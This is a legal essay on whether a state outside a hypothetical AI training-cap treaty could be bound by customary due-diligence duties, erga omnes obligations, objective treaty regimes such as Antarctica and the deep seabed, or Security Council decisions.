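A holdout state might avoid every rule written specifically for AI and still owe other countries ordinary care under law that already binds it. People who make this argument often call the duty *erga omnes*, meaning that a state owes it to the international community as a whole, or call the danger a common concern of humankind. Neither label can bind a state to a rule that did not bind it before, so the duty must have another source, most plausibly the customary duty to prevent harm to other states. The International Court of Justice explained that customary duty at length in its opinion on climate change, the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

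### Who may complain of a breach

Obligations *erga omnes* entered international law through a dispute about Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Catalonia. Belgium maintained that Belgians owned most of the company's shares. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain on the shareholders' behalf. The International Court of Justice (1970) dismissed the claim because any wrong was to the company, and as a rule only Canada could bring a claim for a Canadian company.

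In paragraph 33 of the judgment, the judges distinguished a state's duties to another state from its duties to "the international community as a whole". The latter are "the concern of all States", and every state has a legal interest in seeing them kept. Paragraph 34 gives examples: the bans on aggression and genocide, and the basic rights of the human person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination. Neither paragraph affected the result, but Memeti traces the concept's first appearance in international law to them.

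*Erga omnes* ("towards all") concerns which states may complain when somebody breaks a rule, though people often take it to mean that the rule binds all states. Custom forbids a government to torture its own citizens, whatever treaties it has joined. On the traditional view, though, no other government had a claim over such torture, because the victims were not its nationals. If the duty is *erga omnes*, any government may demand that the torture stop.

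The rules given as examples in paragraph 34 bind every state because they are general international law, not because the obligations they create are owed *erga omnes*. If the 150 parties to the AI treaty declared that their cap created obligations *erga omnes*, the holdout would still be free to exceed it.

Standing to complain was a contested issue in 1970. Four years earlier, the Court had dismissed Ethiopia and Liberia's case over South West Africa on the ground that neither country had a legal interest of its own in how South Africa treated the territory's people. Lawyers widely read paragraph 33 of the 1970 judgment as a retreat from that decision. The retreat was cautious, because the Court said later in the judgment that the worldwide human rights treaties did not entitle states to protect victims regardless of nationality.

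A state with standing may still have no court that can hear its claim. In 1991, Portugal sued Australia over a treaty that Australia had made with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia occupied at the time. In its 1995 judgment, the International Court of Justice agreed that self-determination was a right *erga omnes*, but it refused to decide the case because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction.

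### Peremptory norms and duties among a treaty's parties

Every peremptory norm creates duties owed to all states, but duties owed to all states, such as those in the climate opinion, need not be peremptory.

States owe some duties, called obligations *erga omnes partes*, only to the other parties to a treaty that protects an interest they all share. For example, Belgium invoked the Convention against Torture to demand that Senegal prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom survivors accused of mass torture. Habré had lived in Senegal since 1990. In 2012, the International Court of Justice held that any party to the Convention could ask for an end to another party's breach because all parties had an interest in compliance. Belgium therefore did not have to show that Senegal's inaction had specially affected it.

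The Gambia accused Myanmar at the International Court of Justice of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar objected that The Gambia, a country in West Africa, had suffered no injury. In 2022, the Court rejected the objection because both states were parties to the Genocide Convention and every party has an interest in preventing genocide.

These rulings would help the 150 states police one another. If one party secretly exceeded the AI cap, another could complain without proving any damage to itself. The rulings would not help against the holdout, because it has not ratified the treaty, whereas Senegal and Myanmar had ratified the treaties that other states invoked against them.

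### What other states may do

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the usual guide to the consequences of a breach. Courts treat many of its articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. The articles distinguish states injured by a breach from states that only share an interest in the rule.

If a country breaches an *erga omnes* duty by letting a factory poison an ocean current, a neighbour whose fishery is destroyed by the poison is an injured state and may claim compensation. Under Article 48, a distant state whose waters are clean may still demand that the pollution stop and ask for assurances that it will not start again. The distant state may also insist that the polluter compensate the neighbour, but it cannot claim money for itself.

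Whether the distant state may go beyond demands is disputed. It can always use retorsion, such as ending voluntary aid to the polluter. Countermeasures are harder to justify because they would be unlawful if the polluter had not broken the law first. *Countermeasures*, the Commission's commentary, describes them as a feature of a decentralised system in which injured states vindicate their own rights. Article 54 preserves the right of states with standing under Article 48 to take "lawful measures", but does not specify whether these include countermeasures.

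The Commission deliberately left the legality of collective countermeasures uncertain. Kaplan (2018) recounts that it first had a provision recognising and regulating them, but replaced it with a savings clause after a handful of influential states strongly opposed the earlier text.

There are good arguments for and against letting states that have not been injured take countermeasures. If only injured states may take them, a government that tortures its own citizens faces none, because it has injured no other state, and nobody can enforce the duty it owes to all of them. But if every state may respond, powerful countries could decide for themselves that a rival has broken the law. Thirty countries might also each take a proportionate measure, and the combined effect could be wildly disproportionate.

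Practice has moved towards allowing collective countermeasures. In 2022, Western governments froze Russian central bank reserves in response to Russia's attack on Ukraine, and some lawyers think that only a right to take such countermeasures could justify the freeze. Schack (2023), in *Collective Countermeasures Upon Request*, found that states' opinions varied widely but that the most recent statements clearly favoured the legality of at least some collective countermeasures.

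A customary AI cap might avoid this problem. Under Article 42, a breach of a duty owed to a group of states injures all of them if it radically changes their position on further performance of the duty. The Commission's standard example is a disarmament treaty, under which each party gives up weapons only because the others do. A training cap is similar, since one country's breach could leave all the rest exposed. If the cap were custom, every state keeping to it could plausibly claim to be injured and take countermeasures without relying on Article 54.

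### Common concern of humankind

The phrase "common concern" began as a compromise. In 1988, Malta asked the UN General Assembly to treat the climate as part of the common heritage of mankind, an idea it had earlier championed for the deep seabed. Common heritage applies to places or resources that no state may claim and whose benefits states must share. Many governments did not want to apply that idea to the air above their own territory. That December, the Assembly adopted Resolution 43/53, which instead called climate change a "common concern of mankind".

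Treating a problem as a common concern does not change who owns the resources involved. The preamble to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity calls the conservation of biodiversity a common concern of humankind while reaffirming each state's sovereign rights over its own biological resources. A rainforest still belongs to the country it grows in, but that country can no longer tell foreign critics that the forest's destruction is a purely domestic matter.

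The phrase "common concern of humankind" appears in the preambles of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the 2015 Paris Agreement. A preamble sets out a treaty's purposes and creates no duties by itself. When the International Law Commission began drafting guidelines on protecting the atmosphere, its special rapporteur proposed the same phrase. The Commission thought the legal consequences of the concept were still unclear, so its 2018 draft used "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole", which it meant as a statement of fact. The final 2021 text returned to "common concern of humankind", but only in the preamble.

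Thomas Cottier, a Swiss scholar of trade law, thinks the concept of common concern could have much greater legal effect. *The Prospects of Common Concern of Humankind in International Law* (2021), a collection he edited, presents it as an emerging legal principle for serious problems that states have failed to solve together. Under this principle, a state would have to cooperate with others on such a problem and act at home without waiting for a treaty. It would then have a basis for pressing other states to do their share, for example by restricting trade in goods whose production worsens the problem.

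A state that stayed outside a treaty would then still have to act at home, and its trading partners would have a legal argument for making its refusal to join expensive.

The obvious objection is that states have never agreed that a common concern creates duties. They have put the phrase in preambles, where it commits them to nothing, and have not specified any consequences. A government that calls something a common concern may mean only that it is willing to discuss it. The label also gives no way to tell which cross-border problems, such as pandemics, financial crises and migration, require action at home.

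In the climate opinion, the judges wrote that "Climate change is a common concern", and in the next sentence called cooperation a legal obligation. This is weaker support for Cottier than it seems, because they had already derived the duty to cooperate from the UN Charter, a 1970 General Assembly declaration, environmental treaties and state practice. The label mattered more when they considered who may complain. They cited the words "common concern of humankind" in the two climate treaties as a reason each party owes its treaty duties to all the others.

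The critics are mostly right that, under current law, calling something a common concern does not itself create duties. States have duties to cooperate on climate change and to act on it at home, but those duties come from other rules. If the General Assembly declared advanced AI a common concern, a holdout state would find it harder to dismiss foreign complaints as interference, but the declaration would not oblige it to cap AI training.

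### The 2025 climate opinion

The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change and what the legal consequences are if they fail. The Court answered unanimously in an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. The opinion is not itself binding, but it identifies rules of customary law, which bind every state.

The central rule is the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. It goes back to an arbitration over a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged land in Washington State. The arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. The Court applied the duty to the climate system, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another and that climate change is different because its causes are global and cumulative.

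A state does not breach this duty merely because harm occurs. It must act with due diligence, which means using all the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm. How much that requires depends on several things:

- **The risk.** Probability and severity count together, and the higher they are, the more care a state must take.
- **Scientific knowledge.** States must look for relevant information as well as respond to what they already know.
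- **Capability.** A rich country with strong institutions has to do more than a poor one.
- **International standards.** Treaties, custom and even some non-binding standards help to show what reasonable care involves.

A diligent state has laws to control dangerous activities and officials who enforce them. It assesses risks beforehand and sometimes has to notify and consult other states. Its laws must cover private companies. If a company's emissions are excessive, the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them, so nobody has to prove that the company acted on the state's behalf.

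The judges set a "stringent" standard for climate change because the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change leave no serious dispute about the danger.

In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that customary duties are the same for all states, so a state outside the climate treaties must also prevent significant harm and cooperate in good faith. It need not conclude a treaty. Cooperating with the parties in an equivalent way may be enough to show that it is meeting its customary duties. If it does not cooperate in this way, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply.

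Foster concludes in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that the United States remains bound by the customary rules after leaving the Paris Agreement. The United States could hardly claim to be a persistent objector to the basic duty, since it relied on that duty to win the smelter arbitration.

A general duty to cut emissions comes close to binding non-parties to a climate treaty, though it does not formally do so. A non-party can still reject the treaty's procedures and choose its own way of cutting emissions. But it will have to justify that choice, and the obvious standard of comparison is the treaty. Staying out of the Paris Agreement therefore does little to spare a government from explaining its climate policy.

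Some of the Court's reasoning is thinner than its older decisions on custom would suggest. Verfassungsblog noted how swiftly the judges concluded that the duty to cooperate is customary. In the North Sea cases, the Court had demanded clear evidence that states believed they were legally bound, but here it relied largely on treaties, declarations and earlier rulings, with a brief reference to state practice. However, more than fifty states and organisations had argued that the duty to cooperate applied to climate change, which is more support than a duty concerning AI would have at the start.

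### Whether the law already requires states to regulate dangerous AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that every state already has a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They accept that experts disagree about the danger and that most who warn of it do not call it highly probable. They base the duty on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, and on the human right to life.

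Under the best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technology, and that it should cover threats to human survival. Waiting for proof of such a threat makes little sense if only the catastrophe itself would provide it.

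Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the contrary authority on the precautionary principle. In 1998, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle or as custom. Some lawyers think it only permits states to regulate under uncertainty and never requires them to. A stronger version would make developers prove that their systems are safe, but Druzin and colleagues concede that this has too little international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds.

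The climate opinion strengthens part of their case. The judges held that precaution guides what due diligence requires, and that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This gives precaution a firm legal role, but only within the duty to prevent environmental harm, so applying it to AI still requires showing that a comparable duty exists there.

It would be a mistake to give up on that too quickly, because the duty to prevent harm has never been only about pollution.

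In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors, the International Court of Justice held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign government's database is more like those mines than like smelter fumes. But the Corfu rule applies only when a state knows about the acts, and governments disagree about how far it binds them online. In 2015, a UN expert group listed a version of the rule among voluntary norms for cyberspace.

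The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which states have never turned into a treaty, fit the extreme case better. They cover hazardous activities that carry a low probability of disastrous harm, and they call for prior authorisation, risk assessment and notification. They apply only to harm through physical consequences, so they would apply more easily to an AI system that might shut down a neighbouring state's power stations than to one that copies its health records.

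The argument from the right to life has the advantage of not depending on any analogy with pollution. States must guard against foreseeable threats to life from private companies as well as from their own officials. Druzin and colleagues cite European cases requiring governments to license and supervise dangerous activities. In one of them, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people two years after an expert report had warned of the danger. The authorities had taken no effective action, and the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life.

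That is a good model for a government that ignores a specific warning about a specific AI system, but a weaker one for a speculative danger that experts dispute. *Daniel Billy v. Australia* supports this distinction. Druzin and colleagues cite the case because the Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise ten to fifteen years away, but the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act.

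The treaties also differ in whom they bind and protect. China has signed but not ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, so the argument against China must rest on customary law. Courts disagree about what a state owes to people abroad. The Inter-American Court accepts responsibility for some cross-border environmental harm, while the European Court refused in 2024 to extend states' climate duties to people in other countries. This disagreement matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters, since a system that could kill everyone also threatens people within the state's own borders.

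Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgently necessary. These warnings also matter under existing law, because a government whose leading developers say publicly that their products might escape control will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen a loss of control.

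The case that states have a duty to take the danger seriously is fairly strong, particularly for systems that could physically harm other countries, but the case that they must adopt any particular restriction is weak. Druzin and colleagues do not claim that states have this second duty, since they leave the form of regulation open.

### What diligence would forbid a holdout

Assume that the duty does cover AI. The holdout would have to take care, but it could decide for itself what to build.

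| What the holdout does | Would it breach a duty of diligence? |
|---|---|
| Refuses to join the AI treaty | No, since states need not conclude treaties |
| Trains a system above the cap after serious testing and with strong safeguards | Probably not |
| Lets companies train and release frontier systems without any oversight | Probably, if serious harm abroad is foreseeable |
| Orders a training run to continue after its own experts predict a dangerous escape | Yes, unless it first deals with the danger |
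| Learns that a system has entered foreign networks and warns nobody | Probably |
| Takes every reasonable precaution, but an accident happens anyway | No |

The second row would disappoint the 150 states most. Diligence is a judgment about reasonable care, so a holdout with excellent safety engineers might meet that standard with a system far above the states' fixed cap.

The cap could still have some influence. By analogy with the climate opinion, the 150 states could cite it as evidence of what careful governments do and ask the holdout to show that its own safeguards are as good. The analogy is imperfect, because nearly every state joined the climate treaties and the science behind them is settled. If most of the countries keeping to the cap had no frontier developers, the holdout could reply that their restraint is weak evidence of how to build such systems safely.

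A leading developer can argue, under the doctrine of specially affected states, that its capability gives it more say over new custom. But if it holds out, a duty of diligence would require it to do more testing and supervision than any other state, because it has more wealth and expertise.

Other states would have trouble getting a ruling on these duties. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has no general acceptance in force either. But the General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, without the holdout state's consent.

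## Treaties that create regimes valid against outsiders

Some lawyers argue that a treaty can itself bind states that never joined it if it creates an objective regime, an arrangement that some states make and every state must respect. The usual examples are treaties that demilitarise a piece of territory or open a canal to all ships.

The obstacle to such regimes is the rule in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, which lawyers often cite in Latin as *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt* (agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties). An objective regime would be an exception to this rule, and the Convention does not provide for one. Lawyers call these regimes valid *erga omnes*, which here means that they bind outsiders, not that every state may complain of a breach.

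Whether a treaty regime is valid against outsiders depends largely on how it affects them. It may give them a right, such as passage through a canal, or require them to accept a fact, such as the existence of a new organisation. It may also forbid them to do something they were previously free to do. The classic cases offer much less support for these prohibitions, which are what worry a holdout state.

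### The Aaland Islands

The Aaland Islands lie in the Baltic between Sweden and Finland. In 1856, at the end of the Crimean War, Russia, which then ruled Finland, promised Britain and France not to fortify them. Sweden had lobbied for the promise but was not a party to it. By 1920 Finland was independent and in dispute with Sweden over sovereignty of the islands. The Council of the League of Nations asked three jurists whether the promise was still in force.

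The League of Nations' *Report of the International Committee of Jurists* (1920) concluded that the 1856 convention demilitarizing the Åland Islands was still in force, that Finland had to comply with it, and that Sweden could insist on compliance, although neither country had signed it.

The jurists inferred from the convention's history that its ban on Russian forts in the Aaland Islands was a settlement of European interests. Its wording made it look like a promise to Britain and France alone, which they could have released Russia from whenever they liked. But before the peace congress, the victors had reserved the right to set special conditions in the interest of Europe, and the ban was the first of them. The congress then attached the convention to the general peace treaty against Russia's wishes, bringing in powers that had not fought in the Baltic. The jurists wrote that since 1815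 the powers had often tried to create "true objective law" with effects beyond the parties.

Finland could not escape such a settlement by declaring independence. Sweden had no contractual right, since the convention did not mention it. But as a directly interested power, Sweden could insist on compliance until the parties validly replaced the settlement. The jurists noted that Sweden had always claimed this right and that the signatories had never disputed it. They added that if Sweden acquired the islands, it would also have to leave them unfortified.

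Sweden had proposed instead that the convention created a servitude, a burden on one piece of land for the benefit of another, like a right of way. The jurists doubted that international law recognised servitudes. They also found it hard to treat Sweden as the land that benefited, because it was not a party to the convention.

This is the best-known authority for objective regimes, but it supports less than it seems to. Sweden gained a right it wanted, and Finland took over islands already subject to the ban. A simpler explanation for Finland's obligation is that some burdens pass with territory to its next owner. The International Court of Justice accepted a rule of that kind as custom in the 1997 Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, which concerned a treaty between Hungary and Czechoslovakia on damming the Danube.

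Governments also kept renewing the ban in new treaties. In 1921, Finland, Sweden and several other states signed a convention that confirmed it and made the islands neutral in wartime. According to nordics.info's *The Legal Basis of Åland's Demilitarization and Neutralization*, the Soviet Union did not sign. It later made its own agreement with Finland. *The Demilitarised and Neutralised Status of the Aland Islands* (1994) also lists the 1947 peace treaty among the sources of the islands' status. Governments would have had less reason to keep signing these treaties if they had all been confident that the 1856 settlement bound every state.

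### International canals

The 1888 Convention of Constantinople opened the Suez Canal to ships of every flag, in war as well as peace, although only nine powers signed it. Britain and the United States agreed in 1901 that a future canal across Central America would be open to all nations on equal terms. In 1977, the United States and Panama declared the Panama Canal permanently neutral and invited other states to sign a protocol supporting its neutrality.

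The Permanent Court of International Justice considered the idea in the Wimbledon case in 1923. In March 1921, Germany had refused to let the steamer Wimbledon through the Kiel Canal because it was carrying munitions to Poland, which was at war with Soviet Russia. Germany said its neutrality required this. But the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany, and the court ruled that Germany should have let the ship pass. The judges compared Kiel with Suez and Panama and described it as a waterway for the benefit of all nations. However, they did not have to decide whether an outsider had any rights, because Germany and the four states that sued it were all parties to the treaty.

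Canal treaties impose duties on foreign ships, which must pay tolls and refrain from hostile acts in the canal. But a ship's owner accepts those duties by using the canal, and a country that never sends a ship through takes on none. The state that controls the territory has usually agreed as well. The future of the 1888 convention on the Suez Canal became uncertain in 1956, when Egypt nationalised the company that ran the canal, but in 1957 Egypt formally declared that it would respect the convention. A treaty can therefore open a canal to outsiders with the territorial state's consent, but this does not establish that a treaty can impose a prohibition on a state that objects.

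### An organisation that non-members had to recognise

In September 1948, members of an armed Zionist group assassinated Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could itself claim compensation from the responsible government. Israel was not yet a UN member, so it could have argued that the UN was a legal person only for the states that had created it.

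The Court rejected that argument in the Reparation for Injuries opinion of April 1949. It said that fifty states, representing "the vast majority of the members of the international community", could create an organisation with "objective international personality". The UN could therefore bring a claim against a non-member. Israel joined the UN the following month and paid compensation in 1950.

This comes closer than the Aaland case to making law for outsiders, since no territory changed hands and the opinion did not depend on Israel's consent. The Court gave very brief reasons, and did not say why fifty states could do this or whether twenty could have.

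But the opinion required little of non-members. Israel had to accept that the UN existed and could bring a claim. Any duty to pay for the killing came from general international law, not the UN Charter. On the same reasoning, a large majority of states could create an inspection agency that every state had to treat as a legal person, but a non-member could still refuse entry to its inspectors. Article 2(6) of the Charter goes further, providing for the UN to make non-members act in line with its principles where peace requires it.

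### Waldock's proposal

Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer who guided the International Law Commission's work on treaties, tried to turn cases like these into a general rule. His draft Article 63 covered treaties that created general rights and duties in the general interest for a particular territory, waterway or area of sea or seabed. Any state with authority over the territory had to be a party or consent. A non-party that did not object within a fixed period after the treaty was registered with the UN would count as having accepted the regime and be bound by its general obligations.

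So Waldock did not propose to bind a state that objected in time. Most of the International Law Commission still attacked the article in June 1964 (*Compte rendu analytique de la 739e séance*, 1964).

Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga of Uruguay complained that every foreign ministry would have to study the treaties other states made and object to them, or risk being bound. Other members pointed out that a state might stay silent because it had never heard of the treaty. Even Shabtai Rosenne of Israel, who supported the article in principle, noted that up to a year could pass between a treaty's registration and its publication. The deadline for objecting would therefore start running before most governments could read the text.

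Members also feared what great powers would do with such a rule. Jiménez de Aréchaga observed that nearly all the textbook examples came from the Concert of Europe, the system through which the great powers managed the continent in the nineteenth century. Radhabinod Pal of India said that the world had changed completely since then. Mustafa Kamil Yasseen of Iraq discussed a theory that such regimes bind other states because their makers are strong enough to enforce them. He said that this explained the practice but did not justify it.

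José María Ruda of Argentina argued that Article 63 was unnecessary. Waldock could have chosen a kind of legislation, custom or consent as the basis for the effect on outsiders, and he had chosen consent, but another draft article already let outsiders consent to treaty obligations. If Article 63 did not require real consent, it would let a few states legislate for the rest. Ruda's objection and the fear of great powers left the proposal with little support.

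Waldock replied that custom forms slowly, while treaties that keep the peace may need to take effect against everyone quickly. His example was the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which keeps that continent demilitarised. He thought it unacceptable for a non-party to claim that Antarctica was ownerless land that anyone could take. Rosenne added that in most members' own countries a parliamentary majority legislates for the minority, and people don't usually call that an imposition. But a parliamentary minority has at least taken part in the vote, which weakens the comparison.

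The International Law Commission dropped the article on objective regimes. Its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the text from which states negotiated the Vienna Convention, explain that some members believed in such regimes while others attributed the same cases to consent or custom, and that a rule recognising them seemed unlikely to win general acceptance. The Commission's *855th Meeting* (1966) records another reason, that the subject extended into branches of law beyond treaties. The Commission therefore left open whether objective regimes exist, and some scholars still defend them. *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes* argues that these treaties can affect outsiders even without becoming custom, although an outsider never acquires the same status as a party.

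### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and nuclear explosions, protects freedom of research, and freezes all claims to territory. Twelve states made it, seven of which claimed parts of the continent. The NUS Centre for International Law's *1959 Antarctic Treaty* (1959) lists 58 parties as of May 2025, which leaves more than 130 UN members outside. If one of those outsiders decided to build a naval base on the Antarctic coast, the parties would want to argue that it was breaking the law, and there are four main ways to do so.

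The Antarctic Treaty might bind non-parties through acquiescence. Hardly any non-party has claimed a right to put soldiers in Antarctica, and the treaty is too well known for ignorance to explain this. But a country with no plans for Antarctica has little reason to object, so its silence is weak evidence of acceptance.

Some outside states did object to the Antarctic Treaty. In 1982, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, raised the question of Antarctica in the General Assembly. The Assembly discussed it every year from 1983 to 1994 and occasionally until 2005 (United Nations, 2025). The treaty's defenders replied that it was keeping the peace and protecting the environment, and that any state could join. That was a fair answer, although a state that joins can vote on decisions only if it carries out substantial research there. Malaysia, the regime's leading critic, joined in 2011.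 Because Malaysia consented, its joining doesn't show whether the treaty could have bound it before then.

Custom is a better explanation, at least for the ban on military activity. The ban is simple and more than sixty years old, and the parties include every major military power and all the states that claim Antarctic territory. As with other treaties, custom is still hard to prove, because the parties are only doing what they promised and most non-parties could not build an Antarctic base if they wanted to. The treaty's procedures, such as inspections of research stations, are much less likely to have become custom.

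The parties might also have had special authority to make rules for the place. Milan Bartoš of Yugoslavia gave the Commission the example of the Danube, where the states along the river are entitled to regulate navigation, so everyone else has to follow their rules. Antarctica fits this model badly. Most countries have never recognised the seven claims, three of which overlap, and nobody claims one large sector. The treaty leaves all of this unsettled. The twelve founders had more experience of Antarctica than anyone else, but that did not give them sovereignty over it.

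Finally, the founders said that they were acting in the interest of all mankind, and on the whole they probably were. That gives other states a good reason to respect the treaty, but it does not explain why those twelve had the right to decide for everyone. They did not represent the great majority of states. Jiménez de Aréchaga, who wanted Waldock's article deleted, accepted that a group that did, such as the founders of the UN, might exceptionally legislate for the world.

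*Le traité sur l'Antarctique comme traité objectif* combines several of these explanations. It argues that the treaty affects outsiders indirectly, through its parties, who use lawful means to persuade them to accept that they should not undermine the regime. This fits what happened with Malaysia and the text of the treaty, in which each party promises to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to see that nobody acts contrary to it. However, a state that resists the persuasion is not bound, so this account gives up the claim that made objective regimes interesting, which is that a treaty can bind states without their consent.

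### The deep seabed

The hardest modern case concerns minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. In 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating this seabed as the common heritage of mankind, managed by an international body. The General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour.

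The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put the principle into a treaty. It provides that no state may claim sovereignty over this part of the seabed, and that nobody may acquire rights to its minerals except under the convention. These provisions are worded to cover every state, not only the parties. The International Seabed Authority grants the contracts for the minerals.

The United States refused to sign the convention because it objected to limits on production, to rules that would have made mining companies transfer their technology, and to how the Authority would make decisions. A 1980 statute already let the government license American companies to mine the deep seabed. The statute disclaims any sovereignty over the seabed and treats mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. A 1994 agreement changed the terms the United States disliked most. The Clinton administration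 signed it, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention, which now has about 170 parties.

On 24 April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 statute, including for areas outside national jurisdiction. Within a week, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. The seabed there holds nodules rich in nickel and cobalt.

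China's foreign ministry said that the order violated international law. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, said that the ban on mining outside the convention binds all states, members or not. In July 2025, the Authority's council asked its legal and technical commission to look into whether contractors were complying with their contracts. That put pressure on The Metals Company, because its other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority and are sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, both parties to the convention. The United States went ahead, and in January 2026 adopted a rule that lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together.

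Acquiescence cannot bind the United States here because the country has objected openly since before the convention existed. Its 1970 vote slightly strengthens its critics' case, but American officials have long argued that the principle did not forbid mining.

Special authority cannot justify binding outsiders here either, since no state has territorial authority over this seabed and the parties can only point to their numbers. The Reparation for Injuries opinion probably means that the United States must accept the International Seabed Authority as a legal person, but not that it needs the Authority's permission to mine. The general interest is a natural basis for a common heritage, but the parties would again be judging that interest on behalf of a state that disagrees with them.

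The remaining question is whether custom binds the United States, and the answer differs for the convention's two main rules. The ban on claiming sovereignty does bind the United States, which has written the same principle into its own law. The rule that only the Authority may permit mining is more doubtful. Its supporters can point to the convention's very wide membership and to the states that changed sides. Britain, France, West Germany and Japan coordinated their own licensing with the United States in the early 1980s, but they or their successors have all since joined the convention. However, nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so there is little practice to serve as evidence of custom. Even if the rule is now custom, the United States has a good claim to be a persistent objector because it objected early, put its position in a statute and has kept that statute in force.

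The dispute also depends on whether the minerals were free for anyone to take before 1982, like fish on the high seas. If they were, critics of the United States have to show how it lost that freedom. If they were never free, a company needs permission from the rest of the world to take them. The Lotus judgment, which held that restrictions on states cannot be presumed, favours the American view.

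The convention may still make American mining expensive. It bars its parties from recognising rights to minerals acquired outside its rules. A miner that needs a smelter or a buyer in one of those 170 countries might therefore face difficulties even if the United States was entitled to issue the permit.

### What the successful regimes have in common

The regimes that outsiders have accepted concern a defined place, such as an archipelago or a canal, or a defined status, such as the UN's legal personality. Their makers had some special claim to settle the matter, because they controlled the territory, had fought over it, or represented nearly all states. Outsiders then accepted the arrangement, usually for decades. It helped that they had to give up very little, since few countries ever wanted to fortify the Aaland Islands or build a base in Antarctica. The seabed regime is well defined and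 a very large majority of states support it, but it would deprive the United States of something it wants, and the United States has not accepted it.

A treaty restricting AI development inside a holdout's own territory would do worse on nearly every count. The territory is defined, but it belongs to the holdout, the one state with an undoubted right to regulate what happens there. Other states could claim an interest, since an escaped AI system might harm them, but Sweden's interest in the Aaland Islands only let it insist on a ban that already applied to the islands. The holdout's open refusal would also rule out acquiescence. Even Waldock's article, which the Commission thought went too far, would have required the holdout's consent, because it allowed a treaty to create an objective regime for a territory only if the state in charge there had agreed.

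## Security Council decisions that bind all UN members

The UN Charter is also a treaty, but nearly every state has joined it, and it lets the fifteen governments on the Security Council impose duties on all 193 UN members. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States have permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

In June 2010, the Council voted twelve to two, with one abstention, to tighten sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. Brazil and Turkey voted against the resolution but still had to apply the sanctions, as did UN members with no seat on the Council.

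### How the Charter makes a decision binding

Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter defines none of these terms. In 2014, the Council called the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, although it involved no attack. Once the Council has found a threat, it can order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade or diplomatic relations.

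Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. Not every paragraph of a resolution is a decision. A paragraph that begins with "decides" normally creates a duty, while one that begins with "urges" does not.

If a member's duties under the Charter conflict with another treaty, the Charter prevails under Article 103. Libya lost an argument on this point in 1992. Britain and the United States wanted it to hand over two men accused of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya replied that a 1971 treaty on aviation crimes let it try the men itself, and asked the International Court of Justice to protect it from pressure. Before the Court ruled, the Council ordered Libya to comply. The Court then refused Libya's request, because the duty to obey the Council appeared to override any rights under the 1971 treaty.

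Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles as far as peace requires. The jurist Hans Kelsen read it as an attempt to bind non-members, but the article places the duty on the UN itself. Switzerland, which did not join the UN until 2002, applied the 1990 sanctions on Iraq but maintained that it did so by choice. Whether non-members are bound would matter again if a state left the UN to escape a resolution.

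### Whether members consented in advance

The simplest view is that Brazil and Turkey consented to the Iran sanctions when they joined the UN. They accepted a procedure in which they could be outvoted, much as members of the European Union do. States likewise agree to arbitration without knowing who will win.

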